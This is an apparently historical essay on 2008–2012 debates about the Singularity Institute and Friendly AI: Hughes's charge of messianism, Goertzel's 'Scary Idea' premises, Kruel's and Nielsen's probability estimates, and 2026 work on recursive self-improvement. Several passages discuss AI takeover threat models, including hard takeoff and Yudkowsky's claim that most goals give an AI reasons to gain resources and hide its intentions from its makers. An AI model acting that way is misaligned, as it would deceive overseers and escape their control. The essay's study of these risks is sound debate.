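Hughes found fatalism and certainty of utopia in Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. He found fatalism and certainty of apocalypse in people like Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who was sure AI would eventually kill enormous numbers of people. He found messianic faith "among some followers" of SIAI, who exaggerated the importance of "certain activities that will supposedly create friendly AI".

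Hughes complained only that some of SIAI's followers overrated one particular kind of work. In the 2010 essay he named none of them and quoted none of them. He did not say that they were wrong to think AI dangerous, nor did he accuse them of fatalism. He could hardly have done so, since a person who thinks that one project will save the world believes that at least some human effort matters a great deal.

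Hughes (2012) later broadened the claim in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, an article for the journal Zygon. He dropped the words "some followers" and described the same chapter as treating Yudkowsky and SIAI themselves as the "messianic" version of the Singularity movement. He called their work a "semi-monastic endeavor to build a literal deus ex machina" and a form of magical thinking. Anyone who cites Hughes against SIAI ought to say which version they mean.

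By 2012 Hughes also had a grievance. In the Zygon article he wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and push out the left, and that they had since come to dominate the movement with the help of money from the investor Peter Thiel, SIAI's main backer. In January 2010 he had said only that he and Treder had "decided to step back". Both accounts can be true, but by the time of the later one Hughes thought his side had lost a fight to the people he was describing. That is a reason to treat his descriptions of them with caution, though it doesn't affect whether his argument works.

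The later article explains the messianic charge better. According to Hughes, most Singularitarians believed that nothing could stop the technology, that governments were too slow and stupid to prevent a catastrophe, and that only a few programmers working on what he called "friendliness code" could make any difference. Messianic faith in his sense therefore includes a good deal of fatalism about what anyone else can do. Hughes wanted governments to regulate dangerous technologies and pay for safety research, so he had a political reason to dislike the idea that only programmers matter.

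He also quoted a reply from Wikipedia, which he presumed was written by a Singularitarian. It listed ways in which the Singularity differs from the Rapture: the outcome is uncertain, it depends on what people do, insiders get no special privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. If SIAI's supporters really believed the first two points, they were neither certain of the outcome nor fatalistic about it. But those beliefs don't rule out messianic faith, because people who think that one act will save the world also think that the outcome depends on what people do.

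### Concern about risk becomes official

Hughes wanted transhumanists to keep worrying about extinction. He cited Bostrom's 2001 paper on the subject as an example of "anti-millennial realism". Bostrom had sorted the ways the human future might go wrong into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", and had included slow decline into an evolutionary dead end as well as sudden extinction. Hughes also recommended *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux 2009), which argued that people have a moral duty to pursue enhancement even though progress is an illusion and the future looks bad. (Verdoux was a pen name. Hughes credited the paper to Torres, who later helped to coin "TESCREAL".) Hughes agreed with much of the paper but thought it would not inspire anyone.

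His best evidence that the realists were winning was a change to the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's statement of principles. In the 1998 version, transhumanists held that people would do better to embrace new technology than to ban it. They wrote that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" and needless bans kept people from its benefits, and also tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war.

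In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ replaced these passages. The new text opens with the "serious risks" facing humanity, includes the statement that "not all change is progress", and lists reducing existential risks (risks of extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become) first among urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding. Hughes named six people who voted for it, all connected with the IEET: himself, Treder, Bostrom, George Dvorsky, Michael LaTorra and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who published an attack on SIAI's central claim in October 2010.

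So by 2010 concern about extinction was official transhumanist policy and no longer confined to one institute. The shift was limited, since the old text had mentioned extinction too and the board mainly changed the emphasis. The new text also warns "especially" of the misuse of technology, whereas SIAI mostly feared a machine that well-meaning people had built and nobody had misused. A transhumanist could vote for the new wording and still think Yudkowsky was badly wrong, as Goertzel apparently did.

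The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, also responded to Hughes's essay on its blog, Futurisms, which criticised transhumanism from a broadly conservative position. Kyle Munkittrick, writing for the IEET in April 2010, called the blog "refreshing", although he said nearly every post made him bang his head against his desk. Its post of 10 March welcomed Hughes's attempt to find a middle way between utopia and doom, but the blogger thought the new Declaration so generic that it could describe the duties of any society. The blogger's deeper complaint was that transhumanists define progress as the removal of limits and never say what people should do with their longer lives. This raises a serious question about the purpose of transhumanism, but it doesn't help to decide how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be.

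### Accepting the comparison and returning it

Giulio Prisco saw no problem with the resemblance to religion. In another essay in the series, Hughes had asked whether transhumanist speculation about godlike minds betrayed the Enlightenment's commitment to science, and answered "In principle, no." Prisco quoted this on his blog the same month. He left it to future generations to work out how to resurrect the dead or build natural gods, but he allowed himself to contemplate such possibilities, and called the result "a fusion of Enlightenment and spirituality". In 2015 he answered the charge of fatalism, telling a critic that he and like-minded transhumanists "don't make predictions, but plans".

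Because Prisco was talking about his hopes, he could agree that they resembled a Christian's without weakening his position. SIAI could not answer the comparison so easily, because it was asking people to believe a warning and needed reasons that would persuade somebody who didn't share those hopes.

Michael Anissimov, who worked for SIAI and wrote the blog Accelerating Future, tried to reject the comparison outright. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) quotes a post from that March in which he denied that the Singularity was "the Rapture of the Nerds". He called it "a very likely event" for any intelligent species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence. He stopped short of certainty and made the forecast conditional on survival, but it is still close to the confident talk about the course of history that Hughes would complain about a year later.

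In November 2009 Anissimov turned the charge of being religious back on the bloggers at The New Atlantis. According to their reply of 29 November, he had endorsed a claim that all the prominent opponents of transhumanism were religious, and had said that these opponents wanted immortality as much as he did but "think they can get it through magic". The bloggers answered that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and neither does exposing the beliefs underneath it. This is right, and it also answers most of the people who called SIAI a religion. But a few paragraphs later the bloggers departed from this principle themselves, writing that transhumanists mostly argue from "faith and fantasy".

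In the comments, Anissimov agreed that he had refuted nothing. He admitted that he had read no religious material on the site and had assumed its authors were religious. He still thought that religion shapes people's judgements about such things even when they don't mention it.

Yudkowsky had posted the first comment there, before Anissimov's retreat. He challenged the bloggers to name a single paper by a "bioconservative" (someone who opposes using technology to alter human nature) that dealt with advanced transhumanist writing, by which he meant work by Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Max More or himself. They offered several by their colleague Charles Rubin, a political scientist. The next comment, apparently from Yudkowsky, conceded that one of these, a 2008 book chapter, "seems reasonably engaged". Another reader remarked instead that Yudkowsky had put himself on the list.

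In the spring of 2010 Anissimov tried a different approach, claiming that Christianity and Islam were transhumanist because they promise an escape from death and an upgrade to something like an angel. Rubin rejected this in The New Atlantis, arguing that biblical religion is about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects things of people, and that transhumanism has no such God. He compared calling transhumanism a substitute for religion to offering someone Coke in place of red wine because both are dark and drinkable.

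One commenter answered Rubin with a list of transhumanism's religious features that included superintelligent AI as "Coming Savior/Destroyer". Rubin replied that a word becomes less useful the more things it covers. Within a few months of each other, Rubin, a conservative critic of transhumanism writing for a journal that Anissimov had assumed was religious, argued that transhumanism was not a religion, and Hughes, a former director of Humanity+, traced some of its beliefs to Christian prophecy. They disagreed mainly about which features of a religion count, with Rubin thinking of God and obedience and Hughes of a story about how history ends.

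### Caution as a pose

By 2011 The New Atlantis had begun accusing transhumanists of only pretending to be cautious. That spring, malware infected Anissimov's blog, and the journal enjoyed pointing out how often ordinary technology defeated people who wanted to remake the world with it. Anissimov protested that he always stressed the risks, and that only transhumanists drew attention to technologies whose failure could cause extinction.

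A New Atlantis blogger replied that Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil and others like them functioned as "a sort of disinformation campaign". Their warnings, the blogger argued, let other transhumanists tell themselves that somebody was looking after the dangers and go back to longing for the future with a clear conscience. The blogger's best example was a post in which Anissimov cheered the idea of deliberately warming the planet. He soon deleted it because the plan might release methane from the seabed and cause catastrophic warming.

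This is a fair criticism of Anissimov. But people can sincerely preach caution and still practise it badly, and it is hard to see what his carelessness shows about Bostrom. Yudkowsky later demanded an indefinite halt to research, which one would not expect if his role were to reassure people. Kurzweil is also an odd choice for a list of people who talk too much about danger, since Hughes had criticised him for hardly talking about it. The one reader who commented on the post asked whether the blogger would prefer that nobody wrote about the ethics at all.

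In a follow-up that summer, a blogger at The New Atlantis who had studied AI and computer security wrote that anybody who understood the basics would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing that complex software will be "friendly". He saw this as a reason not to bring about a Singularity. Yudkowsky agreed that such a guarantee would be difficult, but concluded that somebody had better start working on one because he expected other people to build the AI anyway.

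The journal's best material came from an appeal Anissimov made in late June 2011, asking his readers to support the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network. They could join "an elite group of far-sighted individuals" by giving at least 5% of their income, about half of a traditional tithe, or find a job through the network if they wanted to make their lives "actually mean something". One of his commenters wrote, "Harold Camping called, he wants his crazy back", referring to the radio preacher who had predicted the Rapture for that May.

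Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) reported on an essay by Stross on 22 June, and Anissimov attacked the essay the next day. Stross expected no sudden leap in machine intelligence and suggested there might be grounds for heavily regulating AI research. Anissimov answered that he and his allies would do "whatever it takes, within reason" to get a good Singularity, and that if one country shut them down they would move to another. The New Atlantis compared this to Marxism and called it "the logic of crusading totalitarianism", arguing that people with such an important goal soon find that everything is within reason.

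The comparison is overblown, since companies often move abroad to escape regulation. Even so, Hughes could hardly have found a better example of messianic thinking to quote than these two posts. The network's description of itself is much more mundane. According to *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network*, an announcement on LessWrong, its members compared careers, helped one another find interviews, and gave money to SIAI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and a third charity.

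### When important work becomes messianic

Suppose an engineer finds a crack in the dam above a town and says that repairing it is the most important job in the valley. She may be wrong about the crack, but nobody would call her thinking messianic. If she also said that only she could repair it, that evacuating people was pointless, and that the repair would end poverty in the town, people would start to wonder whether it was.

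SIAI's supporters usually put their case in the engineer's terms. *The mind-killer*, a post on LessWrong, begins from the guess that few of the site's readers would give humanity more than a 95% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Anyone who cares at all about future generations, the post continues, must therefore regard reducing the risk of extinction as the best contribution they can make. But that doesn't follow. A danger can be enormous without there being anything useful for a particular person to do about it. The argument needs another number:

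value of the work = chance of disaster × share of that chance the work removes × what is at stake

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, 8 billion lives are at stake, and the work removes a thousandth of that chance. The work then saves 1.6 million lives on average, which is an excellent reason to do it. If it removes only a billionth of the chance, it saves between one and two lives on average, even though the danger is just as great. In these terms, messianic thinking means believing that one's own group can remove a very large share of the chance and everybody else almost none, without being able to explain why.

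The usual explanation is that few people work on AI safety. A commenter on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later article on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that this is largely why the work seems so useful. This claim weakens as more people join in, since the thousandth researcher probably adds less than the tenth. But someone who believes in a chosen saviour has no reason to think the saviour matters less when help arrives. One way to tell the two beliefs apart is to see how believers act when other people take up the work. The career network, which sent its members' money to three different organisations, does fairly well on this test, but Anissimov's "elite group" does not.

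Hughes describes messianic believers as thinking that the right act will "ensure" utopia. Yudkowsky had less confidence than that, since by 2008 he thought a single mistake could be fatal. People who feared a machine apocalypse did not act as though they had found a redeemer either. Hughes himself remarked in 2012 that few of them had done more than give a couple of dollars to friendly AI research.

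The work might also be worthless because nobody could succeed at it. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* makes the best case for this. Its example is a robot babysitter deciding whether to let a child have ice cream. To be sure of doing right by the child, the robot would have to settle open questions in medicine, psychology and parenting, and to guarantee ethical behaviour in general, its designers would first have to "solve all of ethics". Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by having the machine work out what people would want after reflection. That may not help if people would still disagree after reflecting, and the essay gives good reasons to think that hard moral choices never go away. But the essay sets a very high standard, since a robot could get the ice cream wrong, and so be a poor babysitter, without killing anyone.

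The most messianic-looking part of SIAI's theory is the idea that a few people will build one machine, once, and that this will decide everything. SIAI got this idea from its expectation of a hard takeoff, a very fast rise of an AI from about human ability to far beyond it. If a machine could leave everyone else behind within weeks, its builders would decide a great deal, and it would not be messianic to say so. If the rise took decades, other researchers and governments would have time to correct the builders' mistakes, and it would be foolish to think that everything depended on one team's code. Hughes's definition requires the faith to be misplaced, and studying the people who hold it can't show whether it is.

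## The 2010 dispute over Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine that SIAI warned about. In 2008 SIAI provided some of the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source project to create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and solve problems as broadly as people can. He was also SIAI's Director of Research for a time, although by his own account the only research he directed there was OpenCog. By the autumn of 2010 he chaired Humanity+ and was still an adviser to SIAI. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010), published on 29 October, explained why he rejected the institute's most alarming claim.

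Goertzel had recently described his AI project on his blog, and readers influenced by SIAI had filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail before it killed everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure the AI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this reader probably had no direct connection with SIAI, but others had sent him similar messages in public and by email. He replied that people who avoided creating beneficial AI because of speculative worries were "killing my grandma", since advanced AI could cure diseases and lengthen lives. He proposed the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" and more or less admitted that the argument was getting silly.

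Goertzel did not call SIAI a cult or a religion in the essay, which the IEET also carried. He praised its conferences, said he was glad it existed, and agreed that AI could wipe out humanity. He objected to what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that progressing towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks AI is a terrible risk but still rejects the Scary Idea.

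### The four premises

Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself. It has four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly turn into something with little or no respect for the real ones.
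- Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He granted that the argument makes sense if the premises are true. But he didn't accept them.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. His one doubt was that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that keeps a mind from squashing others, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. A commenter on Hanson's *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a reply to the essay, gave the usual answer to such hopes, which is that a pocket calculator already keeps its goal separate from its problem-solving, and an engineer could improve the problem-solving indefinitely without changing the goal.

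This premise is flawed because nobody proposes to pick a mind at random. Goertzel made this objection to Anna Salamon of SIAI in 2010, when she gave a guest lecture to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. He described the exchange in an online debate, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. By his account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and gave the odds about random minds as her reason. He replied that he planned to give his machine friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care among people.

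The argument then depends mostly on the fragility of human value. If getting an AI's values slightly wrong is as deadly as choosing them at random, it is no comfort that the designers will be trying to get them right. Goertzel thought human value was fairly robust, because it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms. But this shows only that people can live with many varieties of human value, and a programmer who leaves something out may not have produced one of them. A reader on LessWrong made a related objection, that the real problem was programmers underestimating how hard it was to get an AI's values right at the start, rather than the values drifting later. Another compared the problem to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts that nobody has tested. Goertzel hoped that the AI could learn its values from people, as children do, but the same readers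 pointed out that tigers sometimes bite the arms off the handlers who care for them.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely until an AI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about whether a takeoff would end well if it began with an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. That would depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to identify.

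### Proof and experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could provide the proof SIAI wanted. A mathematical proof applies to a real computer only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists sometimes revise those. Nor could a proof rule out his example of aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat it. The proof would also require a precise mathematical goal for friendliness, and he thought human values were too fuzzy and changeable for that. He called Yudkowsky's plan, in which the machine works out what people would want after reflection, "a great SF notion". He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might provably keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power. He suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

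If unproven AI is deadly and proof is impossible, nobody should build advanced AI at all. So even if Goertzel's doubts about proof are justified, they support his own plan only if he is also right that the danger is smaller than SIAI thought.

One LessWrong reader pointed out that there is a lot of room between having a proof and hoping for the best. The reader agreed that a complete proof was infeasible and thought it would be as likely to contain bugs as the program itself, but still wanted researchers to move in that direction, because at the time they mostly published everything and took no precautions.

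Goertzel proposed instead that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would use these experiments to try to develop a theory of how intelligence and ethics work in machines. Humanity would then decide what to do next with much better knowledge than it had in 2010. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

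As Goertzel acknowledged, the plan makes no sense to someone who accepts the Scary Idea, because one of the early systems might take off and destroy everyone. The two sides therefore disagreed about method largely because they disagreed about how quickly AI would become dangerous. Experiments are the obvious way to learn about dangerous AI if it arrives after decades in which robots get visibly cleverer, but they are much less useful if it arrives during an experiment.

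Goertzel worried less about sudden takeoffs than about malicious people, who might misuse early systems or rush to create a superhuman AI that "then does bad things of its own volition". He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader asked whether it was, and the difference seems small, since SIAI had always feared that somebody careless would build a superhuman AI first.

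### Hanson's reply

Goertzel had named Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as well-informed people who also rejected the Scary Idea. Hanson confirmed that he wasn't "big on friendly AI", but his reasons were almost the opposite of Goertzel's.

Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if it could, he thought its creators were very unlikely to be able to control it with a provably friendly design, and that a small, secretive team was even less likely to be the one to do so. But he expected world economic growth to speed up suddenly and most future intelligence to be machine-based. He considered it inevitable that competition would produce creatures whose values people dislike. "So in this sense I see a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely", he wrote.

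Hanson saw little point in trying to prevent this outcome. He thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for humanity's descendants to have different values, as people today differ from their ancestors, and he considered an attempt at world government more dangerous than the outcome it was supposed to prevent. So he accepted a good deal of SIAI's forecast but disagreed about how bad it was and what to do. A list of experts who reject the Scary Idea doesn't show that they reject the same part of it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late.

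### Kruel's request for numbers

Three days after the essay appeared, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked SIAI to show its working. He did not object to SIAI's existence. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (Kruel, 2010), he asked for the decision procedure that had made Friendly AI its top priority, with numbers and an explanation of where they came from. He wanted a paper that covered, among other things:

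- how the risk compares with other risks of extinction, and how slowing AI research might itself do harm;
- how likely a sudden takeoff is compared with a gradual and controllable one;
- whether a superhuman mind would be dangerous without some enabling technology such as advanced nanotechnology;
- why most AI researchers disagree.

Kruel also thought that the apparent emptiness of the universe might be evidence against the Scary Idea. If runaway machines commonly destroyed the civilisations that built them, some of the machines should have spread far enough for us to see. But we would also see none if technological civilisations were very rare.

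One reader told Kruel that nobody had the data, that any figures would be guesses to the nearest order of magnitude, and that publishing them would only give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. Kruel answered that he wanted formulas with variables, so that readers could put in their own guesses and see what followed, and wasn't asking for figures that could survive peer review. This seems a reasonable request to an organisation that was recommending a research priority and accepting donations for it. A group from LessWrong meetups in southern California said they had started something similar, a diagram of the ways AI might lead to disaster, to which anyone could add their own probabilities.

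Goertzel joined the discussion and predicted that a formal version would show a wide spread of uncertainty. He expected that nobody could then confidently say that unproven AI would almost certainly have bad consequences, as the Scary Idea holds, or that it almost certainly would not.

Other commenters tried out some numbers. One defended the comparison with the Holocaust by arguing that a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Another replied that if the same AI also had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, then by that reasoning the person who refused to switch it on would be guilty of the Holocaust. A third pointed out that this holds only if further work couldn't improve the odds. This last reply matters most, because SIAI was asking Goertzel to do the safety work first, and neither of the other two commenters had included that option.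 (The third commenter also thought that Holocaust analogies almost always do more harm than good.)

Commenters also argued about takeoff. One thought AI might be hard to build but easy to improve once a prototype worked, and suspected that AI researchers resisted this idea because it would make their present struggles look trivial. In this commenter's view, researchers imagined a Manhattan Project with plenty of money for safety, when they should have imagined Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew. Others replied that early prototypes usually accomplish little and take decades to improve. Someone else remarked that progress after Kitty Hawk would have been different if airplanes could design airplanes as well as they fly.

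A reader also tried to find out what Bostrom believed. Another recalled that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50% and the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI arrived, at about 20%. If that is right, Goertzel could fairly say that Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea, though most people would still find a 20% chance of catastrophe frightening.

### Whether SIAI had an argument

In early 2012 Goertzel debated the question with Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined SIAI the previous September and was now its executive director. Goertzel had already had much the same argument with at least six people connected with SIAI. They would begin by saying that unproven AI was almost sure to kill everyone. When he challenged them, they would fall back on saying the risk was above zero and it was better to be safe than sorry. Michael Anissimov had promised to write a rigorous case but had not done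 so.

Goertzel wanted SIAI to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition without one. Muehlhauser, SIAI's director, said that the idea was common there but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He planned to try formalising the arguments, then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing. His public admission is some evidence against the charge of dogmatism.

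Muehlhauser's concession doesn't settle whether Goertzel was right in 2010, because several relevant pieces already existed. Yudkowsky had a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that also contains Hughes's chapter. Kaj Sotala, a supporter of Friendly AI, quotes Yudkowsky's chapter at length on an undated page where he answers 14 objections. He argues that a machine can be dangerous without being hostile, just as people who burn down a forest to build houses need not hate the animals in it. He also says an AI might improve quickly because its owners could add hardware, it could copy itself, and it could rewrite its own software.

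To illustrate how fast a hard takeoff could be, Sotala borrows a scenario in which AIs do the research and each generation runs twice as fast as the one before. The first takes two years to develop the second, which takes one year to develop the third, which takes six months to develop the fourth. If this continued forever, the infinite series would be over in four years. The scenario makes a hard takeoff easy to picture, but it assumes that each step is no harder than the last. Sotala concludes only that it is "by no means" a given that society will have time to adapt.

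The passages he quotes from Yudkowsky's chapter are more specific. Yudkowsky argued that neural networks are opaque and that evolutionary programming does not precisely preserve a program's goal. He feared that researchers would end up with powerful techniques that were unsuitable for Friendly AI, so that building one would mean starting again. This is an argument, but it depends on his view that Friendly AI requires a goal that stays exactly the same through repeated self-improvement.

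In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a Singularity is plausible within the next couple of hundred years. Goertzel offered the paper as a model of the careful argument he wanted from SIAI, and Muehlhauser wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written it ten years earlier. But a plausible Singularity might still go well, so the paper could not serve as SIAI's argument for the Scary Idea.

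One LessWrong reader found Goertzel's complaint odd, because the argument he claimed to have constructed was exactly the one the reader had been finding on the site. Another said that a single link to a well-organised version would refute him, but that nobody seemed to know of one. Both were right. The premises were all in print, and a patient reader could assemble them, but nobody had published an argument that they made the feared outcome highly likely rather than just possible.

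Goertzel's own case had a similar gap. In the dialogue he imagined a machine whose goal was to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and Muehlhauser said he didn't know what that meant. Goertzel then argued more convincingly that following explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so real systems may run partly on other processes and drift away from goals like this one. But such a machine might also drift away from good goals, unless something made it drift only in directions people would like. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view, and added that SIAI had none for its own.

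By this time Goertzel was calling the people who left nasty comments on his blog "SIAI zealots", though he excluded the institute's leaders. He had mentioned that he strongly suspected extrasensory perception was real. One reader of the dialogue, noting that Goertzel also believed in hard takeoffs, became slightly less confident in them, which slightly weakened SIAI's credibility.

### Yudkowsky's later list

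By 2016 Yudkowsky was presenting the case differently, as four statements. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied, and Caplan answered each one.

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI can be intelligent and have almost any goal, so it won't automatically be nice. | Agreed that AIs are not automatically nice |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources, improve itself and hide its intentions. | Agreed |
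| AIs may possibly gain ability very fast, or end up far more capable than people. | Disagreed, "at least in spirit" |
| Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem to solve. | Disagreed |

The list no longer mentions random minds or proofs, and its conclusion is that people must solve the problem, not that they are highly likely to die. The list is much easier to defend than the Scary Idea. Its weak point is the word "possibility" in the third statement. Caplan complained that almost anything is possible if the word is taken literally, and asked for a probability and a date. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that only probabilities matter. He declined to name a year for advanced AI, but said he seemed to be planning for somewhere between 8 and 40 years.

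Caplan thought Hanson had won the "Foom" debate with Yudkowsky over hard takeoff. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He said the list needed a stronger premise to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would make such AIs on purpose. A reader pointed out a problem with this second answer. If almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seize resources and deceive its makers, people could build a dangerous one by accident.

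Another reader gave each of the four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and decided there was probably nothing to worry about. But the fourth statement is supposed to follow from the other three, so it isn't a separate condition like them. Even a 6% chance of a machine destroying the world would be well worth worrying about.

### What multiplication can settle

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, had tried a more careful version of this calculation by January 2011. He considered three events:

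- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

C is the Singularity, and it need not involve anyone's death. Nielsen assumed that C requires B and that B requires A, which gives

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

He then asked what range of values a reasonable person could choose for each factor. He based his limits on how little is known about how intelligence works and on evidence that people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100% certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the factors, a reasonable person could put the chance of a Singularity anywhere from 0.2% (0.1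 × 0.1 × 0.2) to about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Nielsen regarded both ends as extreme and thought a moderate person would choose a figure between roughly 1% and 50%.

The Scary Idea needs a slightly different calculation. It assumes that somebody builds advanced AI, so the first factor drops out. It ends with extinction, so the calculation needs a new factor for the chance that such a transformation kills everyone. My figures for that chance would be no better than anyone else's, so I use Nielsen's widest range, 0.1 to 0.9. With that range, the result again runs from 0.002 to 0.729.

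SIAI's forecast needed several things to go wrong in a row, but equally cautious guesses about each step can produce either a large overall probability or a very small one, so neither sceptics nor SIAI's supporters could use this to dismiss the other side. The strongest version of the claim is harder to defend, because being 90% sure of extinction after three such steps requires being about 97% sure of each, and that would take very good evidence.

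Nielsen's readers found problems with the method. One called the whole subject a religious question, "a seemingly secular sort of Eschatology". Another noticed that the answer depends on how many steps the author counts. If someone splits the last step in two and gives each half 0.2 to 0.9, the range for that step goes from 0.2–0.9 to 0.04–0.81, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to the probability of the original step. That is true, but people who guess at each half separately may not notice that their guesses break this rule. A third reader doubted that C requires B, since intelligent software that people could copy and run quickly might transform the world without becoming cleverer than a human. In that case the product leaves out some of the ways a Singularity could happen.

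### The premises in 2026

Developers now do more or less what Goertzel recommended. They build a system, study how it behaves, and use what they learn to build the next one. The incidents of 2026 have given them much to study. None of the leading companies waits for a mathematical proof of safety. The last step of his plan, in which humanity decides together whether to continue, has been harder to carry out, and companies have mostly made that decision themselves.

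Yudkowsky's 2008 fears about technique seem more justified now than they did then. Today's leading systems are neural networks, the opaque kind of program he singled out as a poor basis for Friendly AI. Whether developers can make such systems reliably safe anyway is still in dispute. In 2022 Sotala added a note to his page saying that nobody used the term "Friendly AI" any more.

The takeoff premise has changed most, because economists can now attach some measurements to it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, without any growth in human labour or computing power. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better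 algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The direct effect is how past discoveries change the pace of new ones, apart from help from AI. To use invented figures, suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the loop through AI adds 0.5. The total is 0.8, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of new gains by only 0.8%, and growth gradually slows. If the loop adds 0.8 instead, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. Sotala's four-year scenario implicitly assumes a total above 1. So did the mathematician I.J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an explosion may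 not follow even if machines do all the research, because new ideas may become harder to find.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, came into use. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

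Even crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a hard takeoff of the kind SIAI feared, because AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If a training process has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one stage's share to almost nothing, the whole process still needs about half as much computing power as before, and progress stalls until something improves the other stage. AI systems might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at everything else.

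For Goertzel's method to work, researchers need time to learn from one system before a much more powerful one arrives. An estimate of 9%, below the threshold of 15%, suggests that progress is not yet too fast for this. But Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and stress how uncertain both the data and the model are, so the true figure could be above 15%.

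## The charge that supporters of friendly AI form a cult

Goertzel's complaint about "SIAI zealots" concerned how people had treated him, and he exempted the institute's leaders. Other critics were less careful. Calling a group a cult can mean that it believes something ridiculous, or it can be a claim about its conduct, which anyone can check by finding out who gives the orders, who pays and what happens to members who leave.

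### What would make it a cult

In *The Singularity Cult*, John Horgan (2025) uses "cult" mostly to mean that belief in the Singularity is ridiculous. In 2008 he was the "token skeptic" at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people he calls true believers. He then considered them harmless techies who were too smart to worship God and worshipped technology instead. ChatGPT and Donald Trump changed his mind. Some of the world's richest men now hold a version of the belief and are close to a president who has cut back the regulation of AI.

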